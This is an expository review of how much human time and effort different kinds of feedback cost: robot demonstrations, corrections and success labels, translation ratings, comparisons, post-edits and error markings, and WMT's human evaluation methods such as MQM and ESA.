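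People also found guiding the arm by hand less mentally demanding, rating it 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.9 for the joystick and 3.7 for gestures. They found it less frustrating too, at 2.1, compared with 3.6 for the joystick and 3.0 for gestures. The joystick was the least physically demanding, at 1.6. Everyone who answered said guiding by hand was easiest, but two people would still rather use gestures in future. The averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so it seems one of the eight people didn't fill in the questionnaire.

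In a successful replay, the robot repeated a recorded movement with the objects in the same places, which doesn't show that it learned the task. It might have failed if the peg had been a few centimetres to the left. A robot that has to handle new positions usually needs many demonstrations. If the robot needed 100 working demonstrations of cable wrapping, people would spend about 70 minutes guiding it by hand, or more than four hours using gestures, assuming they didn't get faster with practice.

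People can't always guide a robot arm by hand. They need safe access to the robot and enough strength to move it, and their bodies may block the cameras the robot learns from. Large projects therefore tend to use remote control, even though it takes longer.

### Why dexterous tasks take longer to demonstrate

A gripper can move along three axes and rotate around each of them. People using the joystick had to break a movement into separate shifts and turns, and sometimes stopped to think about which button to press. This matters little when picking up a peg, but it matters more with a probe, which has to reach the right point at the right angle.

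With two arms there is even more to control. Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, used a robot with two six-jointed arms and a gripper on each, so operators had to set 14 values at every moment. They did this by moving a pair of smaller "leader" arms, which the robot copied. This lets an operator command many joints at once, but most leader arms have no motors to push back. An operator pulling a credit card out of a wallet can't feel the card catch and has to judge the contact by sight. Leader arms with force feedback exist, but they are harder to set up.

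Operators work slowly and fail more often without a sense of touch, and their performance also depends heavily on skill. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) notes that novices typically move more slowly than experts, make more mistakes and produce less steady demonstrations. Allshire and colleagues recorded one operator who took an average of 59 seconds to fold a T-shirt and another who took 205 seconds and folded less neatly. The faster operator therefore produced better demonstrations, and more than three times as many per hour.

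Demonstrations also have to cover enough different places. Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues (2024) collected *DROID*, a dataset of everyday tasks in homes, offices and laboratories. For each new scene, people had to wheel in the robot, position and calibrate the cameras, and enter a list of possible tasks. They then typically recorded about 20 minutes of movement before going somewhere else. Occasionally, the software also prompted them to change the lighting, nudge the robot's base or move objects around.

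### The people and hours behind a large dataset

For DROID, 50 people at 13 institutions used 18 robots over 12 months. They recorded 76,000 successful demonstrations, totalling 350 hours, in 564 scenes. About 16,000 other attempts failed, or 17% of all attempts. The successful recordings average seven hours per person, but people must have worked longer than that, because this figure leaves out failed attempts, moving the robot and putting objects back. Crowd workers then wrote up to three descriptions of each demonstration.

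More recent datasets are much larger. Allshire and colleagues released ABC-130K, which has 134,806 recordings of 195 tasks, totalling 3,553 hours, including 269 hours of T-shirt folding. They compare it with AgiBot-World, which has about 3,000 hours, and with the 720 hours of two-armed demonstrations released with *MolmoAct2* (2026). Recordings in ABC-130K last 95 seconds on average, compared with 17 seconds in DROID, partly because many tasks have several stages. One person working 40 hours a week would need about 89 weeks just to perform the recorded movements.

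Robots are getting cheaper, so human time makes up a larger share of the cost of collecting demonstrations. AgiBot-World used a robot that costs $30,000, while the two-armed station for ABC-130K costs $8,000 and the one for MolmoAct2 costs less than $6,000. If operators earned $25 an hour, paying them for the recorded hours in ABC-130K would cost about $89,000, enough to buy 11 of its stations.

Some recordings also require a second person. In *Duet* (2026), which covers tasks for two cooperating robots, the most experienced operator demonstrated the tasks by operating the robots, and an assistant sometimes reset the workspace between attempts. Recording people doing the tasks with their own hands required neither an expert nor an assistant, but these recordings are harder for a robot to use because human hands don't move like grippers.

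### Why copying tends to stop near the demonstrator's level

In pure imitation, a robot learns to predict what the demonstrator would do next. If the demonstrator pauses before each fold, the correct prediction is a pause, and nothing in the recording shows that skipping it would be better. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) points out that imitation can at best match the demonstrations. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), about a humanoid robot for shops, adds that a robot trained only by imitation cannot improve from its own experience.

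Robots often do worse than their demonstrators because small errors accumulate. A robot with a 1% chance at each step of making a mistake it can't recover from will finish a 100-step task only 37% of the time. Skilled demonstrators rarely make the same mistakes, so their recordings contain few examples of how to recover.

Allshire and colleagues found that a robot can closely reproduce its teachers' habits. During training, they labeled each recording for the network with the operator who had made it. They could then make the network fold T-shirts in the style of the 59-second operator or the 205-second operator.

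| Requested style | Shirts finished | Average time | Neatness of finished shirts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59-second operator | 8 of 10 | 237 seconds | 4 high, 3 medium, 1 low |
| 205-second operator | 5 of 10 | 277 seconds | 1 high, 1 medium, 3 low |

With only ten attempts in each style, the difference in completion could be due to chance, but speed and neatness both changed in the expected direction. Even in the better style, the robot took four times as long as the operator, counting each unfinished attempt as 390 seconds, the time limit.

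A robot trained only on the better operator's recordings finished 2 of 10 shirts. Those recordings totaled only 19.5 hours, and Allshire and colleagues had to stop the training early because the robot was overfitting. A project that pays for only its best demonstrators may therefore end up with too little data.

A robot can sometimes outperform the people who demonstrate a task to it. If it imitates many people, it may avoid one person's occasional slips. If it infers a reward function from the demonstrations instead of copying the actions, it can search for a trajectory that scores higher than any it has seen, although the result will only be as good as the inferred reward.

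### Behaviour that people can judge but not show

Sometimes nobody can give a useful demonstration. In 2017, for example, Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip. A person would have struggled to demonstrate it, because it meant controlling the force at every joint many times a second. But anyone can see which of two short clips looks more like a backflip, and the robot learned the movement from about 900 of these comparisons. They took less than an hour of human time, or under four seconds each.

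The human time was short partly because the robot could practise in simulation, where falling over does no harm. A real arm moves much more slowly and can hurt somebody. For this reason, Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, avoid learning by trial and error. Their robot calculates the best movement directly from the reward function it has learned.

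People may also be unable to demonstrate ordinary movements. Mehta and Losey give the example of someone who wants a cup moved to the far side of a table but can't reach that far. All of their demonstrations will stop partway, so collecting more of them will only raise the probability the robot assigns to the wrong goal. The same person can easily tell which of two movements brought the cup to the other side. Assuming a lower β wouldn't help, because the error is always in the same direction.

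Someone who compares a robot's attempts can tell it which was better but, unlike someone giving a demonstration, can't show it a movement it never tries. Comparisons alone failed in the video game Montezuma's Revenge for the same reason.

### Corrections as a middle way

A correction can show the robot something new without the person having to perform the whole task. Mehta and Losey's system learns from demonstrations, corrections and comparisons together. It makes slightly distorted copies of each demonstration and trains a neural network to give the original a higher reward than the copies. For each correction, the network learns to score the corrected stretch above both the robot's original stretch and distorted copies of the correction. For each comparison, it learns to score the chosen movement higher.

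The researchers first tested different mixes of feedback with simulated people, who taught an arm to carry coffee close to a table or around a laptop. Each learner received six pieces of feedback. A mix of two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons produced significantly better movements than any single type or pair of types (p < 0.05).

Corrections were also the best single type of feedback. Mehta and Losey attribute this to timing, since the robot updated its reward function after each correction but received all the demonstrations before learning anything. Corrections may have done well because the simulated person could respond to what the robot had learned. Demonstrations might have been more useful if people had also given them one at a time.

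Next, 15 people taught a real arm, five on each of three tasks. They used the mixed system and three other learning methods, again giving each one six pieces of feedback. The mixed system learned better movements than all three alternatives when the task was to keep away from the person, and better than two of them in the other tasks. But the methods used different learning algorithms as well as different feedback, so this doesn't show how much the mix itself helped. People didn't find it significantly easier to give feedback to the mixed system.

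Two of the other methods let people correct part of a movement instead of demonstrating all of it. Nobody made corrections, because after two demonstrations the robot's movement was still so far from what people wanted that it was simpler to start again. Corrections save effort only once the robot can do most of the task.

Teaching took about 10 minutes in total with the mixed system and more than 15 minutes with two of the alternatives, which needed extra time to train. Mehta and Losey suspect the difference in time affected which methods people preferred.

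They also simulated 500 people who cared about three features of a movement, but gave the DemPref algorithm only two of them. Its movements got worse as it received more comparisons, because it fitted every answer using only those two features. The neural network didn't depend on a list of features and ended up performing better. When DemPref was given all three features, it did better than the network. Calculations of information gain have the same weakness, since an answer can rule out many candidate rewards and still mislead the robot if the true reward isn't one of the candidates.

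### Taking over while the robot works

Many recent systems collect corrections during normal operation. A person watches the robot, takes control when it gets into trouble, fixes the problem, and hands control back. These corrections show the robot what to do in the situations where it fails, whereas a full demonstration mostly repeats steps it can already do.

Allshire and colleagues used this method to teach a robot to fold cardboard boxes. Their general-purpose network couldn't do the task at all. They collected 10 more hours of demonstrations, under stricter rules so that operators would fold the same way, but performance reached only 24%. The robot seemed to have learned the overall task but couldn't make the small adjustments it required. They then added two rounds of corrections, each with 1 to 1.5 hours of recordings, and found these crucial for good performance.

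People controlled the robot for about 30% of the recorded time in the first round (roughly 18 to 27 minutes) and 15% in the second (roughly 9 to 14 minutes). The operator still had to watch the rest, so the method saved more effort than time within each session. No robot received another two or three hours of demonstrations instead, which would have been the fairest comparison. Allshire and colleagues expect that more demonstrations would also have helped, but consider it too expensive to collect so many for every difficult task.

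Corrections can add a modest amount to the time demonstrations take. *Low-Cost Mobile Bimanual Manipulation for Long-Horizon Toilet Cleaning* (2026) describes 200 demonstrations of about 1.5 minutes each for a toilet-cleaning robot, followed by 50 corrected runs of about 2 minutes each. The demonstrations took about 5 hours and the corrected runs about 1 hour 40 minutes, not counting the time spent preparing each run.

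Other systems combine corrections with reinforcement learning, so the robot also learns from its own attempts. HIL-SERL, introduced in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), stores demonstrations and corrections and reuses them throughout training. In *ReF-HIL* (2026), which builds on this approach, people gave 20 successful demonstrations for each of five tasks on a real arm, then corrected the robot with a six-way controller while it practised.

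At the robotics company Physical Intelligence, Amin and colleagues applied a similar idea to a much larger model, π∗0.6, which had already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. The robot attempts a task many times, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure. A separate network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. Amin and colleagues use these predictions to label each action as better or worse than expected, and train the robot on all of its labeled attempts. They always label human corrections as better than expected. When they use the trained robot, they prompt it for actions with that label.

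A robot practised assembling boxes in a factory over two rounds, each of which included 600 attempts without human control and 360 in which an expert could step in. The number of boxes it completed per hour doubled, and it succeeded about 90% of the time both at folding the box and at labelling it within ten minutes. If each attempt lasted five minutes, an expert would have to watch for 30 hours per round to supervise the 360 attempts.

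Amin and colleagues found that corrections alone were unlikely to be enough. Taking over from the robot disrupts its movement, and even experts don't do it consistently. Corrections fix large mistakes well but do little to improve subtler qualities such as speed. A robot can get faster by practising, as long as it has a record of which attempts succeeded and how long they took.

Success labels were sometimes enough without corrections. The robot reached a success rate of over 90% at folding T-shirts and shorts after one round of 300 attempts, and after a second round it completed 50% more items per hour than at the start. In another experiment, the robot often folded a shirt with the collar facing the wrong way. After two rounds of 600 labelled attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time.

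A label can take much less human time than a correction because the person may only need to see the result. If checking a folded shirt takes 30 seconds, 600 labels take five hours. Somebody still has to reset the scene and repair any damage. The robot had also learned from demonstrations before it began to practise. Without them, it would probably have failed almost every time, and it would have learned very little from 600 "failed" labels.

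## Training a translation system on ratings, preferences, corrections and error markings

A person who reads a machine translation can rate it, compare it with another, correct it, or mark the wrong words. Between 2018 and 2020, Julia Kreutzer, Stefan Riezler and colleagues at Heidelberg University trained translation systems on all four kinds of feedback. They measured quality mainly with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human translation. Their systems were far weaker than today's language models, so the scores are mostly of historical interest.

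### Ratings against comparisons

An online shop's translation system had failed to learn from 148,000 star ratings by users, and researchers suspected that the ratings were unreliable. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler therefore tested whether people are more consistent when they rate single translations or when they compare two (*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). They had two systems translate German transcripts of TED talks into English, and picked 400 pairs of translations that were similar in length but different in quality. Sixteen students rated the 800 translations one at a time on a five-point scale. Another 14 compared the two translations in each pair and were allowed to state no preference. The researchers showed a quarter of the material twice to check how often each person gave the same judgment again.

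The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

| | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between people | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| The same, adjusted for each person's use of the scale | 0.28 | Not possible |
| Agreement with one's own earlier answers | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| How easy people found the task (10 is very easy) | 4.8 | 5.7 |
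| Correlation of the learned reward with translation quality | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Improvement of the translation system, in BLEU | 1.1 | 0.8 |

People agreed with themselves more often on comparisons than on ratings, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16). Different people agreed slightly more on ratings than on comparisons after the researchers subtracted each person's average rating and divided by the spread of their ratings. If a strict rater averages 2 and a lenient one averages 4, a 3 from the first and a 5 from the second are both one point above the rater's average. There is no similar way to remove a person's habits from comparisons.

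The researchers first trained a reward model, a network that predicts how people would judge a translation. They trained it to predict the adjusted score when the feedback was ratings, and used the Bradley–Terry model when it was comparisons. The translation system then produced new translations and learned from the reward model's scores for them. The system's BLEU score rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with ratings and to 27.8 with comparisons. Training directly on the 800 rated translations, without a reward model, raised it to only 27.5.

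### Why ratings came out ahead

Kreutzer and colleagues attribute the better result to the reliability of the adjusted ratings. Reliability can't be the whole explanation, because the gap was just as large when a program supplied error-free feedback. The correlation was then 0.26 for simulated ratings and 0.13 for comparisons.

A more likely cause is that people only compared translations of the same sentence. Adding ten points to every translation of one sentence wouldn't change the result of any comparison, so a reward model can't learn from comparisons whether a translation of one sentence is better than a translation of another. But the researchers tested the reward models by ranking 1,314 translations of different sentences, and in that test these arbitrary offsets count as mistakes. The offsets matter less when the translation system is choosing between versions of one sentence, which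 may be why the two types of feedback were closer in BLEU than in correlation.

Comparisons also lose information when the two options are about equally good. "No preference" can mean that both translations are excellent or that both are useless, while ratings distinguish the two cases.

The researchers didn't measure how long either task took. Someone who covers all the material, including the repeats, gives 1,000 ratings or 500 comparisons. Counting the German originals, the ratings require reading 2,000 sentences and the comparisons 1,500. Comparisons produced 73% as much improvement as ratings for 75% as much reading, so the two types may have helped about equally for the time people spent.

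Discarding inconsistent raters raised agreement on the adjusted ratings to 0.51. But it also removed the work of half of the 16 people and did not improve the translation system.

### Correcting a translation or marking its wrong words

In *Correct Me If You Can*, Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020) measured how long people took to give feedback. Ten students, eight of them training as translators or interpreters, worked on German translations of English TED talks. Each person corrected 100 sentences, marked the wrong words in another 100, and chose between the two methods for 100 more.

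A correction took about five times as long as a marking, or 42 seconds longer on average, which implies roughly 10 seconds per marking and 52 per correction. Corrections needed 0.6 clicks and keystrokes per character, 20 times as many as markings. The researchers conclude that markings took "several orders of magnitude" less effort, which overstates both differences.

A correction gives the system a complete sentence to imitate. A marking shows which words are wrong, but not what should replace them, so it needs a different training objective. The system learns to increase this total:

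total = sum over every word t of δ(t) × log P(word t, given the source sentence and the earlier words)

Here δ is +0.5 for an unmarked word and −0.5 for one marked as an error. For example, the system translated "He killed 63 percent" as "Er starb 63 Prozent", where "starb" means "died". If the annotator marks "starb", the system can increase the total by making that word less likely. Lowering its probability from 60% to 30% adds 0.35, while raising the probability of a correct word from 50% to 60% adds 0.09. Earlier researchers had set δ to 1 for correct words and 0 for wrong ones, so training never directly discouraged a wrong word. Penalising wrong words worked slightly better.

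The next table shows the results. TER is the number of edits needed to turn the system's translation into a human one, as a percentage of length, so lower is better. The hours are estimates from the average times above.

| Training data | Hours of human work | BLEU | TER |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 23.9 | 58.6 |
| 1,035 corrections | 15 | 24.6 | 57.4 |
| A fifth of the corrections | 3 | 24.1 | 57.9 |
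| 1,042 markings | 3 | 24.6 | 57.4 |

With the same three hours of human work, training on markings gave better results than training on corrections on both measures. With five times as much work, corrections only matched markings on those measures, although the full set of corrections scored higher on a third, METEOR. Three bilingual judges compared a sample of the new translations with the original system's. They preferred the new translations 49% of the time after the system was trained on corrections and 43% of the time after it was trained on markings.

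In the researchers' plot of quality against annotation time, markings overtake corrections only after about 5.5 hours. This is hard to reconcile with their average times, which imply that all the markings together took about three hours, so the crossover point is uncertain.

The position of the marks mattered little. The system still reached 24.5 BLEU when the researchers replaced each sentence's marks with a single number based on the share of words marked. A direct rating of each sentence might have taught it almost as much, but the study didn't include ratings.

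### What each method misses

Annotators can't mark a missing word, and they had no way to mark wrong word order. Agreement between annotators, measured by the share of words they marked or changed, was also lower for markings (0.20) than for corrections (0.54).

When correcting, by contrast, annotators change too much. They left only 0.3% of sentences untouched, compared with 26% when marking errors. They sometimes reworded text that was already fine and still missed a real error, such as a garbled software name. So some of the extra time correcting took went on unnecessary edits.

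When annotators could choose, they chose to mark errors in 62% of sentences, but often preferred to correct sentences with missing or misplaced words. 60% of the annotators said they generally preferred correcting, even though they were paid a flat fee of €100 and would have earned more per hour by marking.

Later researchers have found ways to learn more from corrections and error markings. In *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024), Berger, Exel and colleagues treat each correction as a comparison as well, because the editor intends the new version to be better than the old one. They got the best results by first training the system to imitate the corrections and then training it on these comparisons. They justify the method partly by citing the 2018 study as evidence that comparisons are less reliable than ratings, but that study found the two similarly reliable before it adjusted the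 ratings. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2024) uses errors that professional translators had already marked when judging systems in evaluation campaigns, so the training data needs no additional human work.

Corrections can lose value when a better system replaces the one that people corrected. *StalePO* (2026) examined 24,220 corrected translations from English to Hindi and found them closer to the old system's output (an edit rate of 0.43) than to a newer language model's (0.52). Training a strong model to imitate these corrections can therefore teach it the old system's wording.

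### A system that chooses when to ask

If a system can improve with corrections, with markings or without any feedback, it could learn when to use each. In *Self-Regulated Interactive Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, Kreutzer and Riezler (2019) built a second network, the regulator, to choose. For each sentence, it could request a full correction or a marking, let the system train on its own translation, or skip the sentence.

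They simulated the feedback by comparing each translation with a human one. A correction cost one unit for every character the person would have to change, and a marking cost one unit for every word marked, in this case the correct words. Training on its own output and skipping were free. After each batch of 32 sentences, the regulator received a reward:

reward = improvement in BLEU / (cost + 1)

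One example correction cost 59 and one marking cost 9. To earn the same reward as self-training, the correction would have to improve the system 60 times as much, and the marking ten times as much. All 32 sentences in a batch also shared the same improvement, whichever of them had helped, so the free options got the most credit whenever a batch succeeded.

| Feedback available | Simulated cost | BLEU on new talks |
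|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24.84 |
| Corrections only | 417,000 | 25.60 |
| Markings only | 32,000 | 25.10 |
| Self-training only | 0 | 25.33 |
| Regulator: corrections, markings | 88,000 | 25.27 |
| Regulator: corrections, markings, self-training | 18,000 | 25.23 |
| Regulator: all three, or skip | 68,000 | 25.23 |

The regulator with three options mostly chose self-training. Its choices resembled those of a simple rule that picks the option with the best average reward 75% of the time and another at random otherwise. It didn't seem to save corrections for difficult sentences. Compared with full corrections, the regulator reduced human effort by a factor of 23 and kept about half of the improvement. But self-training alone did slightly better with no human effort, so the human feedback the regulator requested added nothing measurable on these talks.

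Human feedback was more useful when the researchers applied the trained regulators to literary books. There, the regulator that chose between corrections and markings reached 15.00 BLEU, compared with 14.87 for corrections alone and 14.73 for self-training.

Measuring effort by counting actions probably led the regulator to request too few corrections. When real people did the work a year later, corrections took 20 times as many actions per character as markings but only five times as long, so counting actions overstated the relative effort of correcting about fourfold. The simulated editor also rewrote every sentence to match one particular human translation, when a few changes might have been enough. Kreutzer and Riezler acknowledge that they may have overestimated the effort of correcting.

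### Ratings and preferences for language models

Developers of language models usually train on comparisons and keep ratings as supplementary data, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). One reason is that detailed scores take more labour and need precise instructions (*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, 2025).

Later evidence doesn't show that ratings are generally better. In the closest test, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected both types for the same prompts and answers. Annotators rated two answers on a five-point scale, then said which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The researchers trained reward models on each type and tested how often they identified the better of two answers:

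| Training data | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Comparisons, direction only | 91.5% |
| Comparisons with strength | 92.7% |
| Ratings of helpfulness | 93.0% |
| Ratings, then comparisons with strength | 93.7% |

Ratings worked better than plain comparisons, as in the translation study, but recording the strength of each preference nearly eliminated the difference. The two types also complemented each other, since annotators consistently preferred one of two equally rated answers 45.5% of the time. The same people rated the answers first and then compared them, so the rating may have made their comparisons more careful than usual.

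Whitfill and Slocum (2025) explain in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* why the strength of a preference matters. Suppose one model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and another improves the wording on two prompts. The second model wins plain comparisons two to one. Error rates in people's choices don't reliably measure strength either, because people will almost always reject both an obvious spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice.

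Annotators stated how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, which they estimated took 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. In 90% of 401 small tests, training on these amounts favoured the model that people preferred overall, compared with 83% for training on plain comparisons. The results were less clear with a real language model. Fine-tuning it on the amounts made it choose people's preferred answers about as often as fine-tuning on plain comparisons did (51.6% against 51.1%), but it did better on the answers people valued most. Asking how strongly people prefer an answer looks worthwhile, given how little time it adds.

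Researchers can also turn existing ratings into comparisons without asking people for more feedback. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, prove that training on differences between ratings removes offsets that affect every answer to a prompt equally. But it can make the estimates noisier, and neither this method nor training on the ratings themselves is always better. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues got disappointing results when they trained reward models on comparisons derived from ratings.

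Ratings and comparisons have not been about equally reliable in every study. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge Chinese paintings by both rating and comparing them. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between the experts' rankings was 0.80 for comparisons and 0.70 for ratings. The experts made 45,900 comparisons and only 3,750 ratings, but the researchers report that comparisons still produced higher agreement when they equalised the numbers. Ratings were still needed to show how good a painting was on an absolute scale.

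People seem to compare language models' answers more reliably when one answer is much better than the other. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They chose the same side 74% of the time if they had first called an answer "much better", and 59% of the time if they had called it "slightly better". If their errors were independent, they were right about 85% and 71% of the time, and their judgments gave at most 0.38 and 0.13 bits each. With so few comparisons, the difference could be due to chance. The researchers tested their models only on the "much better" judgments, which made the data more consistent but discarded other judgments that people had spent time making.

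## Evaluating language: rankings, scores, best-worst choices and marked errors

People also rate outputs, compare them and mark their errors to show which of several finished systems is best. Machine translation has an unusually long record of this, as the organisers of WMT, a yearly workshop that has become the Conference on Machine Translation, have had people judge competing systems' translations since 2006. As translations improve, the differences between systems shrink and annotators' mistakes can hide them, so the organisers have changed the method several times.

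| Method | Use at WMT | What the annotator does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy and fluency | 2006–2007 | Scores meaning and grammar on five-point scales | Lower agreement than rankings |
| Ranking | 2008–2016 | Puts several translations of the same text in order | Doesn't show how good any of them are |
| Direct assessment | From 2017 | Gives one translation a score from 0 to 100 | Scores vary a lot between people |
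| Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) | From 2021, mainly to test automatic metrics | Marks every error and gives its category and severity | Needs trained experts |
| Error Span Annotation (ESA) | 2024–2025 | Marks errors as minor or major, then gives a score from 0 to 100 | Annotators still miss many errors |
| Contrastive ESA | 2026 | Does the same for several translations side by side | Neighbouring translations can affect a score |

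### Rankings and direct assessment

Ranking translations took annotators less effort than scoring them for adequacy and fluency, and the annotators agreed with each other more, as Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues recount in *Error Span Annotation* (2024). A single ranking also gives several comparisons, since putting five translations in order compares ten pairs.

However, a system's rank depends on its opponents. If annotators happen to compare a system mostly with the strongest ones, it will look worse than it is, and the organisers need a statistical model to correct for this. A ranking also can't show whether this year's winner is better than last year's.

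In direct assessment, the annotator sees one translation at a time and moves a slider between 0 and 100. Some people give higher scores than others, so WMT also published scores adjusted for each person's use of the scale. In the 2020 Chinese-to-English campaign, DeepMind's system came first on the raw scores but sixth on the adjusted ones. All nine raw averages lay between 74.8 and 78.0, so small differences in how people used the slider were enough to reorder the systems.

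### Crowd scores and professional error marking

To save money, WMT relied on researchers and crowd workers for many of its scores. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) warns that the studies supporting the use of crowd workers used older translation systems, whose mistakes were easier to see.

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, tested this by having people judge translations from the 2020 campaign again. They chose ten sets of translations for English to German and ten for Chinese to English, including some by human translators. Professional translators read each text in context and marked up to five errors per segment, which is usually a sentence or a short paragraph. They gave each error a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and called it major or minor. The score is a weighted count:

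penalty = 5 × major errors + 1 × minor errors

Minor punctuation errors count for only 0.1, and a segment too garbled to mark gets 25.

The researchers also had crowd workers and a separate group of professionals rate the same translations from 0 to 6. The table shows where some of the translations ranked under each method.

| Translation | WMT's scores | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, marked errors |
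|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human paraphrase, English to German | 10th | 5th | 3rd | 3rd |
| Second human translation, Chinese to English | 9th | 7th | 2nd | 2nd |
| DiDi's system, Chinese to English | 2nd | 9th | 9th | 9th |
| THUNLP's system, Chinese to English | 8th | 1st | 7th | 7th |

WMT's ranking agreed only weakly with the error markings for English to German, and tended to reverse them for Chinese to English. Professionals placed every human translation above every machine translation, but WMT's annotators didn't. The human paraphrase, which linguists had worded as differently as possible from an ordinary translation, came last in WMT's ranking. Freitag and colleagues suspect that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check. More crowd scores would average out random mistakes, but not a preference that most of the crowd shares.

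Most of the change in the rankings seems to come from who was judging. Professionals who gave a simple score from 0 to 6 produced almost the same ranking as those who marked errors. For English to German, only two neighbouring systems swapped places. The crowd used the same scale and ranked the systems quite differently, although part of that difference may be because each segment had only one crowd rating but three professional ones. WMT's Chinese-to-English annotators were also at a disadvantage because they compared each translation with a human one instead of with the Chinese original.

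Freitag and colleagues argue that error marking separates similar systems better than simple scores do. The advantage is small for two Chinese-to-English systems, from Tencent and DiDi. They were 0.04 points apart on the 0–6 scale and 0.29 points apart in MQM, but MQM scores cover a wider range. As a share of the distance between the best and worst translations, the gaps were 9% and 12%. Unlike a score, marked errors also show developers what to fix.

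The researchers estimate that a reliable ranking needs 951 annotated segments per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English. At 49 seconds each, a typical time for a paragraph in the later study by Kocmi and colleagues, this would take about 13 and 51 hours of expert work per system. With a fixed budget, it's better to annotate three consecutive sentences from many documents than longer stretches of a few. Using the same sentences for every system also helps, so that no system gets easier material.

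### Marking errors without categories

MQM annotators need training in the error categories, and some languages have no trained annotators. Kocmi and colleagues estimate that MQM can cost up to ten times as much per segment as direct assessment. They designed ESA to keep the error marking but make it quicker and open to more people. Annotators highlight each error and label it minor or major, without specifying its type. They use a special tag for missing text. Then they score the whole segment from 0 to 100, with their markings visible.

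The researchers tested ESA on English-to-German translations by 12 systems and a human. Bilingual speakers did one run of the annotation and translators did another, and neither group needed training in MQM. For comparison, ten people with MQM experience annotated the same texts using MQM. To check that annotators were paying attention, the researchers replaced part of some translations with random words.

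| | MQM | ESA |
|---|---|---|
| Typical time per paragraph | 49 seconds | 34 seconds |
| Agreement between people, Pearson | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Agreement between people, Kendall | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Agreement with own answers two months earlier, Pearson | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| Agreement with own answers two months earlier, Kendall | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Damaged version got a worse score | 78% | 86% |
| Annotator marked the random words | 76% | 56% |

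Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Kendall's measures how similarly they rank translations. Both are 1 for perfect agreement.

ESA took about 32% less time than MQM based on the average of annotators' medians, and 23% less based on all annotations pooled. The saving in money was larger because MQM experts earned twice as much per hour. At 34 seconds and half the pay, an ESA annotation cost about 35% as much as an MQM annotation.

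ESA's advantage in agreement between annotators is less certain. The two ESA runs used the same software, but the researchers measured MQM's agreement by comparing their own run with an earlier one from WMT, which used different software. WMT's annotators also marked 3.37 errors per segment, while the new group marked 0.53. Two groups that differed this much were likely to show low agreement under any method.

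ESA and the new MQM run each put 74 of the 78 pairs of systems in the same order as WMT's earlier MQM data, and direct assessment did worse. When the researchers ignored ESA's final scores and calculated penalties from its error markings alone, the rankings got worse. Penalties also grow with length, so a long paragraph can lose more points than a short one of the same quality. Marking errors may therefore help mainly by making people read carefully before they give a score.

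Even so, annotators overlook many errors. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) describes RATE, a process that uses highly skilled professional translators. These translators found 90% of the errors that WMT's ESA annotators had marked, but WMT's annotators had marked only 21% of the errors that RATE found. Another group using ESA marked 52% of those errors. The difference between the two ESA groups suggests that the choice of annotators matters a great deal even when the method stays the same.

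### A second look at the same translation

Annotators could check the work again to catch errors they missed. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) gave professional translators existing MQM markings to edit. Some translators edited their own markings, some edited another person's, and some edited a language model's.

When people checked their own error markings, they kept over 80% unchanged and added new ones, equal to 30% of the original number for Chinese to English and 41% for English to German. A single careful reading had therefore missed many errors that the same person would have accepted. Checking the markings also raised agreement between separate groups of annotators about which of two translations was better, from 53% to 57% for Chinese to English and from 57% to 66% for English to German.

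A second reading by a person takes extra time, which could instead be spent annotating more translations. Starting from a model's markings avoids this extra time and still improved the annotations, but it saved little time overall. It took 12% less time than starting from nothing for Chinese to English, and 2% less for English to German. The models marked far fewer errors than people did, so the translators still had to read everything and find most of the errors themselves. The models were GPT-4 and a version of Gemini 1.0 Pro, and newer ones might save more time.

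Wrong markings from a model could also mislead people, who would save time by accepting them but give less accurate feedback. The researchers tested this by adding false errors to human markings. Translators left 13% of the false errors unchanged in Chinese-to-English translations and 25% in English-to-German ones, and one translator left 79%.

### Several translations on one screen

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that professional annotators in the 2025 campaign used MQM for two of the language pairs that people evaluated and ESA for the rest. For 2026, WMT (2026) chose contrastive ESA, which shows several translations of the same document side by side. The conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the findings as "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale".

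Side-by-side judgment returned ten years after WMT last used rankings, but annotators now also give each translation its own score. The scale has written descriptions, such as 45–60% for a translation that conveys the main ideas but needs substantial revision.

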